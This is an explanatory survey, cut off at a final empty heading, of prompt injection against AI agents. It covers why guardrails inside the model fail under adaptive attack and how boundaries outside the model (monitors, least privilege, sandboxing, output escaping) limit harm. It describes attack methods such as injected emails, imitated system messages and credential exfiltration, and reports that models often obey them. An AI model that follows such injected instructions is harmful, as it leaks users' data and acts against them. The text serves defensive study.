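# Security boundaries between a language model's output and real actions

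## How a model's text becomes an action, and what a security boundary is

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. The continuation might be an answer to a question or a few lines of code, and by itself it does nothing. It can lead to a money transfer or a deleted file only when another program reads it and acts on it. Developers now routinely build such programs, and they call the combination an agent, meaning a language model running in a loop with software that carries out the actions it proposes. Agents search mailboxes, fill in web forms and run commands on programmers' machines, and in the process they read a lot of text that strangers wrote.

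A stranger's text can change what the model writes next, and so what the agent does. Most defences try to make the model itself harder to mislead. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and other institutions, argues that this will never be enough alone, and that developers should also guard the step between the model's text and the action. It compares the model to a process running under an operating system. Whatever code the process contains, it can access only the files the system allows.

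### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a Microsoft paper by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), gives an example that shows every part of the loop. A user asks an agent to summarise the recent emails about Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. One email in the mailbox comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to send the top email to an outside address.

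1. The application assembles a prompt. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system message), the user's request, and a description of each tool, meaning each function that the application is prepared to run. Here the tools are a mail search and a "send mail" function.
2. The model outputs a string of tokens, the word fragments in which it reads and writes. They form either an ordinary reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The first output is a call to search for Project X.
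3. The application parses the output, recognises the call and runs the search with the user's credentials.
4. The application appends the search results to the conversation, attacker's email included, flattens the whole history into one string and sends it to the model again.
5. The model outputs a second tool call. It may be the summary, addressed to the manager. It may be the top email, addressed to the attacker. Both are well-formed calls to the same function.
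6. The application sends the mail and feeds the result back. The loop ends when the model outputs an ordinary reply, which the application displays.

No email leaves the building at step 5. Costa and colleagues put it flatly: it is "the responsibility of the application to execute or not" the calls that a model requests. Their formal version of the loop makes the same division visible. A model is a function from messages and tool descriptions to a tool call or a reply,

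$\mathcal{M}: Msg^* \times \mathcal{F}^* \to ToolCall \mid Assistant$

while a tool is a function

$f: \mathcal{D} \times str^* \to \mathcal{D} \times str$

that takes some arguments and the current state $\mathcal{D}$ of everything the tools can touch, and returns a new state along with some text. The state of the mailbox appears only in the tool's line. The simplest agent in the paper runs whatever call the model outputs, but that is a decision in the application's code, and a programmer can change it.

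A check could stand at several places in this loop.

| Place in the loop | Kind of check | Effect in the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Before search results enter the conversation | A detector for injected instructions | Removes or flags the attacker's email |
| Inside the model | Safety training, system message, marks around outside text | The model ignores the instruction |
| Between the parsed call and its execution | Fixed rules on the function, its arguments and the origin of the data | Refuses every recipient except the manager |
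| On the user's screen, before execution | A request for approval | The user notices a strange address and declines |
| Beneath the tool | Limits in the mail server, operating system or network | The server rejects outside addresses |
| Before the application displays the reply | Rules on links and images | Stops an image whose web address contains mailbox text |

The table includes displaying a reply because that can be an action too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in the ChatGPT app for macOS through which an attacker received users' conversations. The app fetched an invisible image whose address contained the data.

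### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

The attacker's sentence in the email is a prompt injection, which is text from an attacker that a model treats as instructions. It is indirect because it arrived in data that the agent read, and the attacker never had access to the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a milder example in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's model to approve it. Direct injection arrives through the user's own prompt, as when a customer types a message into a shop's chatbot that overrides the shop's instructions. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) traces the direct form, which came first, to attacks by Perez and Ribeiro on GPT-3, and credits Greshake and colleagues with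 describing the indirect form.

People often use "jailbreaking" for all of this. Willison (2024), the developer who named prompt injection, objected in a post called *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Under his definitions, as reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection is an attack on an application and requires the application to join a trusted string to an untrusted one.

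In a typical jailbreak, the user wants text that the model's maker has trained it to withhold, whereas the user in the email example is the victim. Forwarding an email also breaks no content rule, so a model that nobody could jailbreak might still forward it. The two categories do overlap in one case. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged source, such as the system message.

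### One channel for instructions and data

Injection works because the model receives all its input as one body of text. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) describes an agent's conversation as a single growing document that the model repeatedly continues. The user and the model both add text to it, and the application pastes in material such as search results. Developers do wrap each message in a tag that shows its source, such as "user" or "tool", and train the model to give a tool's output less authority than a user's request.

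Ye and colleagues studied how a model represents those tags internally. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical web text wrapped in five different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weights model. Text belonging to one role scored 85% for that role with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in the wrong tag. The internal representation depended on the style of the writing, which an attacker controls, and hardly at all on the tag. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

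Web developers met a similar-looking problem in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a program pastes a visitor's input directly into a query, any SQL in that input can change what the query does. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the query with a placeholder for the input, and the database determines the query's structure from that text alone. The input arrives separately as a value, which the database can store or compare but never runs as SQL, whatever it contains.

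David C argues that a language model has no parser that sorts commands from values and only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Detectors, training and special markings try to add that distinction to a mechanism that lacks it, so David C expects that prompt injection may never have a cure as complete as SQL injection's. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, still described the problem as unsolved in June 2026.

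Unlike a database, which never needs to execute a value as a command, an agent often should follow instructions it finds in its data, such as those in a tool's manual. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to summarise one entry in a software project's issue tracker, discovers that the entry depends on another, and reads that one too. Mechanically this resembles an injection, but the user would want it. So even if instructions were perfectly separated from data, someone would still have to decide which instructions in the data the agent should follow.

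Data can also do harm without containing instructions. If the attacker's email falsely states that Project X shipped last week, the manager receives a false summary. There is a partial equivalent of the parameterised query, in which the application stores a tool's result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. This works for tasks like moving a document between folders, but not for summarising emails, because some model has to read them.

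### The reference monitor and the confused deputy

The idea of placing the check outside the suspect program is more than fifty years old. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that no commercial system could withstand a hostile user in that setting. Designers of commercial systems had assumed friendly users and built controls "to contain accidents or errors".

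Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a component that sits between programs and everything they might access, and checks each request against a list of what is allowed. (The list is in effect a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" in the cells.) The monitor must be tamper-proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson showed that a Honeywell system of the time did not meet these requirements. Its hardware acted as a limited monitor by confining each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000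 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) uses Anderson's requirements as a checklist for agents. A side channel lets data escape unchecked, which violates the requirement that the monitor always be invoked. Having a language model write the policy (the set of rules the monitor applies) makes verification harder.

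In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the working principles the names still used today. Least privilege means that every program runs with the smallest set of permissions its job needs. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They also recommended refusing access by default, because users soon complain about a mistaken refusal, while a mistaken permission can go unnoticed for years.

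For the email task, least privilege would let the agent read only messages about Project X and write to only one address. Complete mediation would require that the agent have no way to send data out except by email. If the agent can also open web pages, it can leak the top email by putting the text in a web address, and the limit on recipients does little to protect it. With both principles in force, the forwarding call fails even if the model follows the attacker's instruction exactly.

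Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions at installation, but an agent's purpose depends on each request. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a user may ask the agent to comment on an entry and a moment later ask it to summarise the entry. The agent's permissions should change between the two requests, when untrusted text is already in the conversation.

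Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. An agent lacks one, because the call that the attacker's email provoked arrives under the user's name and with the user's credentials, just as the legitimate call does.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates this situation with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write in a system directory, because it kept usage statistics there. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. When one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. The compiler had authority from two parties and no way to specify which authority it was using for each file. Hardy's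 solution was the capability, an unforgeable permission that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user without one for the billing file could not direct output there.

An agent that can access the user's mailbox and reads an attacker's email is a deputy of this kind. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because the compiler's flaw could be fixed, while the model's may not be fixable. The article advises asking what would happen if the attacker could use the agent's tools directly, and designing for that. It quotes a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. Applying the rule automatically requires keeping labels on data that record its source.

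### Guardrails and boundaries

A guardrail makes bad output less likely but does not rule it out. System messages, safety training and detectors are all guardrails. A security boundary is a point where software outside the model enforces a rule regardless of the model's output. A check's location matters because, as *AgentKernel* (2026) observes, one successful injection can subvert both a check inside the model's own context and the action it guards. A second language model acting as judge is outside that context, but text written to deceive it can still succeed, so it is also a guardrail.

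Aljumaily and colleagues found that a system can block most attacks even when its model usually proposes the attacker's action. They ran two small open-weights models through 156 attack episodes each, with a monitor that tied permissions to the user's task. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, and the monitor allowed it in 1.3% and 7.7%. The attacks were static, so these figures do not cover attackers who adapt. Under the definition in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a forbidden action that the monitor blocks before it runs is not a violation.

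A boundary depends on its trusted base, the components that must work correctly for it to hold. These include the monitor, its policy and the operating system beneath them, but not the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generally leaves tools out, while Aljumaily and colleagues include them. In the email example, at least part of the mail tool must be included, because a rule about the recipient field is useless if the tool sends mail somewhere else. The monitor must also be able to determine what an action means. It can check the recipient in a call to "send mail", but a mouse click gives it only a point on the screen, and Christodorescu and colleagues consider it senseless to write policies at that level.

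Guardrails are still useful, and their advocates can point to large reductions in successful attacks. The value of a reduction depends on whether the remaining failures happen by accident or because an attacker searches for them. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes software that must survive random errors from software that faces an adversary. Ross Anderson and Roger Needham coined the phrase "programming Satan's computer" for the second kind. Saltzer and Schroeder were stricter and did not count features that only prevent mistakes as security.

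Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that decides correctly 99% of the time. If a tricky email arrived by chance once a week, the user would wait about two years on average for the first wrong action, which many offices would accept. But if an attacker sends 100 differently worded emails, each with the same 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With 300 emails, it is 95%. An attacker who studies each refusal before writing the next email, rather than guessing blindly, should need fewer.

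A good test result doesn't prove that a system is secure, either. The Air Force had "tiger teams", groups whose job was to break into its computers, and Anderson wrote in 1972 that no known team had failed. He still doubted their value as evidence. A successful break-in revealed a flaw, but a failed attempt would show only that the system's security was unknown, because the outcome depended so heavily on who was on the team.

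## Why defences inside the model give way to adaptive attackers

Developers usually test a guardrail by running known attacks against the guarded model and counting how many still work. Often almost none do. Attackers who can study the guardrail before writing their attacks do far better. When researchers attacked twelve published defences this way, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

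### The attacker moves second

An adaptive attacker knows the defence, observes how it responds and changes the attack accordingly. This attacker has the advantage of going second. A developer writes the system message, trains the model, installs a detector and releases the product. The attacker can then study the finished product and try attacks until one works.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe what an adaptive attacker can do. They assume that the attacker knows the system's design, a convention in cryptography that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. The attacker's access to the model varies. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how changing the input would affect the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see either the probabilities the model assigns to each possible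 token or just the finished text.

Nasr and colleagues also give the attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to test whether a defence works at all, and a limit would have made the answer less clear. They accept that some real protections, such as encryption, rely on attacks needing too much computation. But they don't count a defence as secure in that sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. Adding one bit to an encryption key doubles the work of guessing it and creates almost no extra work for the user, and no guardrail has a comparable setting.

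These assumptions can be reasonable even though an outsider doesn't have the parameters of Claude or GPT. For many products, the attacker can open an account, set up a mailbox like the victim's and practise the attack in private. The victim's security team would then see only the final attempt.

### What repetition does to a small failure rate

The arithmetic of the 100 emails, each with a 1% chance of success, applies to any guardrail. If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success is

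$$P(n) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Even if a guardrail fails only once in a thousand attempts ($p = 0.1\%$), an attacker has a 9.5% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and a 63% chance after 1,000. The chance reaches 50% at roughly $n = \ln 2 / p$, or 693 attempts. If the developer makes the failure rate ten times lower, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts, which is a modest obstacle when a program writes and sends them.

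Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for that Anthropic model on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6%, and 100 attempts 63%. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The gap probably arises because the average combines easy and hard targets. Once attacks have succeeded on the easy ones, the remaining attempts go to targets where they may never succeed. The formula therefore overstates what blind repetition achieves across a mixed set of tasks. Learning from each refusal has the opposite effect and raises the success rate, because later attempts are better than earlier ones.

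### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues chose defences from four families. The prompting defences change the text around the untrusted data. Spotlighting puts markers around trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, and RPO adds a passage tuned by an optimisation program to resist jailbreaks. The training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign) teach the model from examples of attacks. The filtering defences (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) put a separate detector before or after the model. The fourth family (Data Sentinel and MELON) depends on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

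Against each defence they ran the kinds of attack they thought most likely to work, from four types:

- **Gradient methods** use the model's internal calculations to adjust the attack text.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress against the defence.
- **Search** has a language model write variants of earlier attempts and keeps the promising ones.
- **Human attackers** entered an online contest with more than 500 participants.

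Meta SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with injected instructions. The search attack raised the rate to 96%.

Nasr and colleagues ran both kinds of test themselves on the defences that wrap around an existing model. The table gives their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo, while the search could query the system up to 800 times per scenario. Both attack columns give the share of scenarios in which the attack reached its goal. The median covers only scenarios where the search succeeded.

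| Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

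PIGuard and MELON both have an attack success rate of 0% in the column for the fixed attack, but a zero there is weak evidence that a defence works. The fixed attack also never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, another model in the study, when it had no defence at all, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer could have given GPT-5 Mini a useless defence and truthfully reported an attack success rate of 0%.

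The remaining defences did no better. RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, so Nasr and colleagues tested them on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Their reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded against StruQ in every case.

The families of defences fail for different reasons. Spotlighting and sandwiching make the user's task more prominent, which does little against injected text that looks like part of that task. The successful attacks on the trained models mostly imitated system-level messages, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify the role of a text by its style. Many of the injections that got past the detectors contained nothing that looked harmful out of context, and a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of ordinary email.

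The MELON defence runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON flags it, because the call probably came from the data and not from the user. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weights model, even though the attacker didn't know about the second run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of MELON, the rate rose to 95%.

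Data Sentinel also relies on a secret. It uses a detector model that must repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text, on the theory that an injection would distract the model and make it fail. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker that passed this check in every case and also made the target model do a task its user had not set. The target did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence in place.

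The human contest offered $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they did not know which model they faced or that a defence might be running. Together, they still beat every challenge. The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and the contestants attempted, while at least one contestant succeeded in each. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because hundreds of them competed against a single run of the search. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

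### How far the result reaches

Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences, so they warn against comparing the percentages. Their search for attacks on detectors also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider attacking a commercial product might never see. The contestants didn't see these scores but still found hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors, so access to the scores explains only part of the result.

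The defences also failed less uniformly than the headline figure suggests. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences make a model no more robust than it is undefended, but in their own results for GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. PIGuard cut it to 49%. Results varied a lot from run to run, so a single run can't show whether Spotlighting helped. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

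More important for the case for boundaries, the study tested no defence that fixes the agent's plan before it reads untrusted data, and none that enforces permissions outside the model. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out three systems that fix the plan first, Tool Filter, CaMeL and IPIGuard. In most of the chosen scenarios, the attack could not have worked against these systems because the injected text arrives after they have chosen their actions. Nasr and colleagues add that such systems suit only a limited range of tasks and make the agent less useful. The results therefore show that twelve guardrails failed, but not whether a boundary would hold, which would need separate adaptive tests.

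In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern seven months earlier with a narrower kind of attacker. They gave the attacker white-box access to the agent and its defences, and designed an attack for each of eight defences. The defences included a detector trained to recognise injections, an ordinary language model asked whether a text contained one, a filter for unnatural text, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of the untrusted data and extra training. The agents ran on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and were tested on 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark.

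Every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time. With no defence, the original attacks had succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and only 9% against the Llama agent. So the Llama agent did much worse with a defence against adaptive attacks than with no defence against the original ones. One detector had caught 61% of the original attacks on each agent, but after the attacker adapted, it caught 1% on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

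Zhan and colleagues tested two small, old models using gradient methods, which need the model's parameters. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient methods unreliable and recommend attacks that work directly on text. The 2025 results from Zhan's group are best read as a warning for people who run open-weights models, because every attacker has white-box access to those models. The results are weaker evidence about commercial systems.

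### Learning from refusals

Neither study separates the effect of learning from the effect of trying many times. The benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) does. In each of its 21 scenarios, a defending model does a job such as sorting support tickets or scoring suppliers, and an attacking model controls part of the text the defender reads. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and remembers its earlier attempts and the defender's answers, while the defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones.

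Jain and colleagues ran 945 of these contests, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each playing both roles. After the first round, the attack success rates against the three defenders were 0%, 0% and 1.0%. After 15 rounds they were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and still rising. Their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0%. Some of the rise comes from the benchmark's design, because its makers revised the scenarios so that attacks could emerge over several rounds.

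A smaller experiment isolated the effect of learning from earlier attempts. On three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests. An attacker without that history won none of 36, with the same limit of 15 attempts. Because repetition alone never succeeded here, the formula for independent attempts would have predicted none of the 13 wins. The difference is too large to put down to chance, although the experiment covered only three scenarios.

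Jain and colleagues also recorded the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them three times against each model. The inputs worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, and in 12% of trials against the other two. An attacker who develops an attack on a private copy of a model can thus expect it to work on the victim's copy more often than not. Because the attacks rarely worked on other models, testing a model with a fixed list of attacks collected against a different one reveals little about how well it resists attack.

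Averages can also hide a model's weakness in particular scenarios. In a scenario where the defender had to protect a password, attackers succeeded against Opus in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. In another, which involved forged claims of authority in a scientific peer review, they succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 contests, against GPT-5.4 in one and against Opus in none. An attacker who knows which model an agent uses can choose an attack that targets that model's weakness.

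In one set of tests, letting the defending model remember earlier rounds also cut the attacker's success rate, from 57% to 31%. An attacker with instructions adapted to that memory succeeded even less often, at 15%. This protection depends on keeping the attacker in one conversation, so an email agent that starts afresh each morning doesn't have it.

The benchmark's main limitation is that the defenders had no tools. Jain and colleagues judged the text of the answers, so a successful attack means that the model produced a forbidden output, which corresponds to a proposed action in a real agent.

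### What the newest models withstand

Several models in these studies are a year or more old, and developers have improved resistance to injection considerably since. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* puts the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark at roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. For Opus 4.5, the rate after 100 attempts was 63%. The two models may not have faced identical attacks, but differences in the test are unlikely to explain so large a gap. If attempts were independent, a 0.1% success rate per attempt would give 9.5% after 100, so Opus 4.7 did somewhat better than that.

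Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's material, reported that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on another Gray Swan test for indirect injection. The rate was 5.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8, and 2.6% and 2.8% for the related models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In browser tests, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

Zero failures in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but if the scenarios were a random sample, it would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% (at 95% confidence, since $0.977^{129} \approx 0.05$). Attackers don't sample at random, so their success rate could be higher. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely solved.

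Much of the protection in browsers comes from safeguards around the model. Citing the system card for Opus 4.8 (the developer's published report of test results), VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them, both with extended reasoning on. A company that builds its own browser agent on the same model without Anthropic's safeguards could see a rate much closer to 31.5%.

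OpenAI reports its results differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 system card. The largest version, Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. For indirect attacks, the kind agents mostly face, the average failure rate was 3.77%. At that rate, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once in about 18 independent attempts, although the Opus 4.5 results suggest that the real number of attempts is higher. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol.

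GPT-Red may also help explain why the numbers have improved. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers on image classifiers found years ago that training on a fixed collection of attacks failed. Meaningful robustness came only from training that created new attacks against the current model at every step, and it covered only the kinds of attack included in the training. An automated attacker that improves alongside the models makes this training more practical for language models, but it would still cover only the kinds of attack it includes.

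Developers are still hard to compare. VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures in March 2026 and found that only one published how attack success grows with the number of attempts. A success rate for one attempt, or for attacks the developer already knew, doesn't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed. None of these figures covers the newest models. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 twice, most recently with the release described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

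Contests among human attackers give a rougher but more independent picture. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a contest that Gray Swan designed with several AI developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and to succeed they had to hijack the agent without the user noticing. Every model failed at least some of the time.

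A model has very little basis for resisting a malicious prompt that its own user unknowingly submits. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher testing the company's own staff sent an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, its programming agent. The prompt read like routine task instructions but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. A defence based on the user's intent had nothing to detect, because the instructions came from the legitimate user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the attack.

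### What guardrails are still good for

Guardrails are still useful because most attackers are not research teams. Many will copy an attack from the internet and move on if it fails. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors are fairly easy to deploy and can stop such unsophisticated attacks. In their tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to zero. When the search succeeded, it took a median of 46 queries against PIGuard, compared with 13 against the undefended model.

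Some guardrails are easy to add. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's prompt, telling the defender to trust the main task over later additions that contradict it. Successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 contests to 70. The paragraph eliminated successful attacks in the two scenarios built on forged authority but made no difference in the one with the password. Other guardrails are easy to install but make the agent much less useful. With PIGuard or Protect AI, the Gemini agent completed 39% of its users' tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that these detectors would keep their limited robustness if developers tuned them to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

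Guardrails also help the defences behind them. A model that ignores most injections proposes fewer bad actions, so a monitor with a gap in its rules has fewer chances to let one through. Anthropic describes its own defences as overlapping, with more reliance on the model's resistance where limits on the environment aren't available. A browser agent that works by mouse clicks is a plausible example, because a monitor can't easily tell what a click will do. The false summary of Project X is another, because the email goes to the right person through the right tool. No rule about recipients would stop it, so the user depends on the model to doubt what it read.

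Adding more guardrails of the same type helps less than it would if their failures were independent. If a model and a detector each missed 5% of attacks independently, only 0.25% would pass both. But an adaptive attacker writes one text to defeat both, and the attacks by Nasr and colleagues kept working even against several guardrails combined.

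## Model output passed to browsers, databases and shells

Some applications have no tool calls to check because they pass the model's text directly to a program that interprets it, such as a web browser, database or shell. This is the easiest place to put a security boundary, because web developers have spent decades protecting these programs from hostile text typed by visitors. Their methods work just as well on text from a misled model, since they don't depend on who wrote the text or why.

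OWASP lists improper output handling among the ten leading risks for applications built on language models. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the risk as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before it reaches other components. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so passing the output on unchecked is similar to giving that person indirect access to the next component. OWASP recommends treating the model like any other user and validating its output.

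OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its LLM Top 10 in August. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by the security vendor Invicti, improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, the largest drop on the list, but the entry's scope grew. It now covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in an answer, as well as text sent to terminals. The ranking gives three quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to data from 7,714 recorded incidents. Invicti attributes the drop to other risks becoming more urgent and doesn't think this one has diminished.

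### Web pages

A browser reads a page as HTML, in which an angle bracket opens a tag and a tag can introduce a script. If an application inserts a model's answer into a page unchanged and the answer contains a script, the browser may run that script as if it were the site's own code. The script can then read the page or act in the user's name. This long-standing web security problem is called cross-site scripting.

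The standard defence is escaping, in which the application replaces each special character with a code that the browser displays as that character. The reader still sees an angle bracket, but the browser doesn't treat it as the start of a tag. The correct replacement depends on where the text will go, so OWASP recommends context-aware escaping. For example, a quotation mark is dangerous inside a quoted part of a tag because it ends the quoted part. In a link, the address can be a script even if it contains no special characters.

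Chat products can't escape everything, because their users expect tables and links. Models usually write these in Markdown, a notation that the application converts to HTML. The application then has to remove anything outside a short list of harmless elements, which is harder to get right than escaping.

A content security policy limits the damage when an application mishandles a model's output. The server sends this set of rules with the page to specify which domains may supply scripts, images and other material. Under a strict policy, the browser refuses to run a script in the output even if the application failed to remove it.

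### Databases

Parameterised queries protect a database when the model supplies only a value, such as an order number that a shop's support agent extracts from a customer's message. If the model outputs SQL instead of an order number, the database searches for an order matching that text rather than running it as a command.

Many applications have the model write the whole query, so that people can ask questions about their data in ordinary English. Parameterised queries offer little protection here, because the untrusted text determines the query's structure. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks such an application to delete every table, without injecting any SQL, and the application runs the resulting query without checking it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises developers not to run model-written SQL directly and to use parameterised queries or strict query builders where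 possible. A query builder assembles each query from parts that a programmer has approved.

An application that must run SQL written by the model can connect to the database through a read-only account. The database checks the account's permissions for every query, so it rejects a deletion however the model words it. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege to the database connection.

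A read-only database account prevents changes to the data but does not keep it secret. If the account can read every customer's orders, one bad query can return them all. The database should therefore limit the account to the current customer's rows, and the application should take the customer's identity from the login session, which the model can't change. A time limit on queries is also useful, because even a read-only query can slow down or block the server.

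### Command lines

A shell is a program that interprets typed commands. Certain characters in a command make it start another command or insert the output of one. Suppose an application asks the model for a word to search for in a folder of documents, and pastes that word into a command. If the model's answer contains one of those characters, the shell may run part of the answer as a separate command, with all the application's permissions. OWASP's first example of improper output handling is passing model output directly to a shell.

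The application can avoid the shell. The programmer chooses the program in advance, and the application asks the operating system to start it with a list of separate arguments. The program then receives the search word as a single argument, whatever characters it contains, much as a database receives a value in a parameterised query.

The program still interprets its own arguments. Many programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, and some options write files or start other programs. A file name can also be a valid argument and point to a file outside the folder. The application has to check for both, for example by working out the full path and confirming that it is inside the folder.

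Fixed commands don't suit a programming agent, because its users want it to write commands nobody anticipated. Such an agent needs a sandbox, which limits what a command can reach while it runs. Even printing text to a terminal carries some risk, because terminals treat certain invisible sequences of characters as instructions to change the display. An application can remove those sequences before printing.

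### How displaying an answer can leak data

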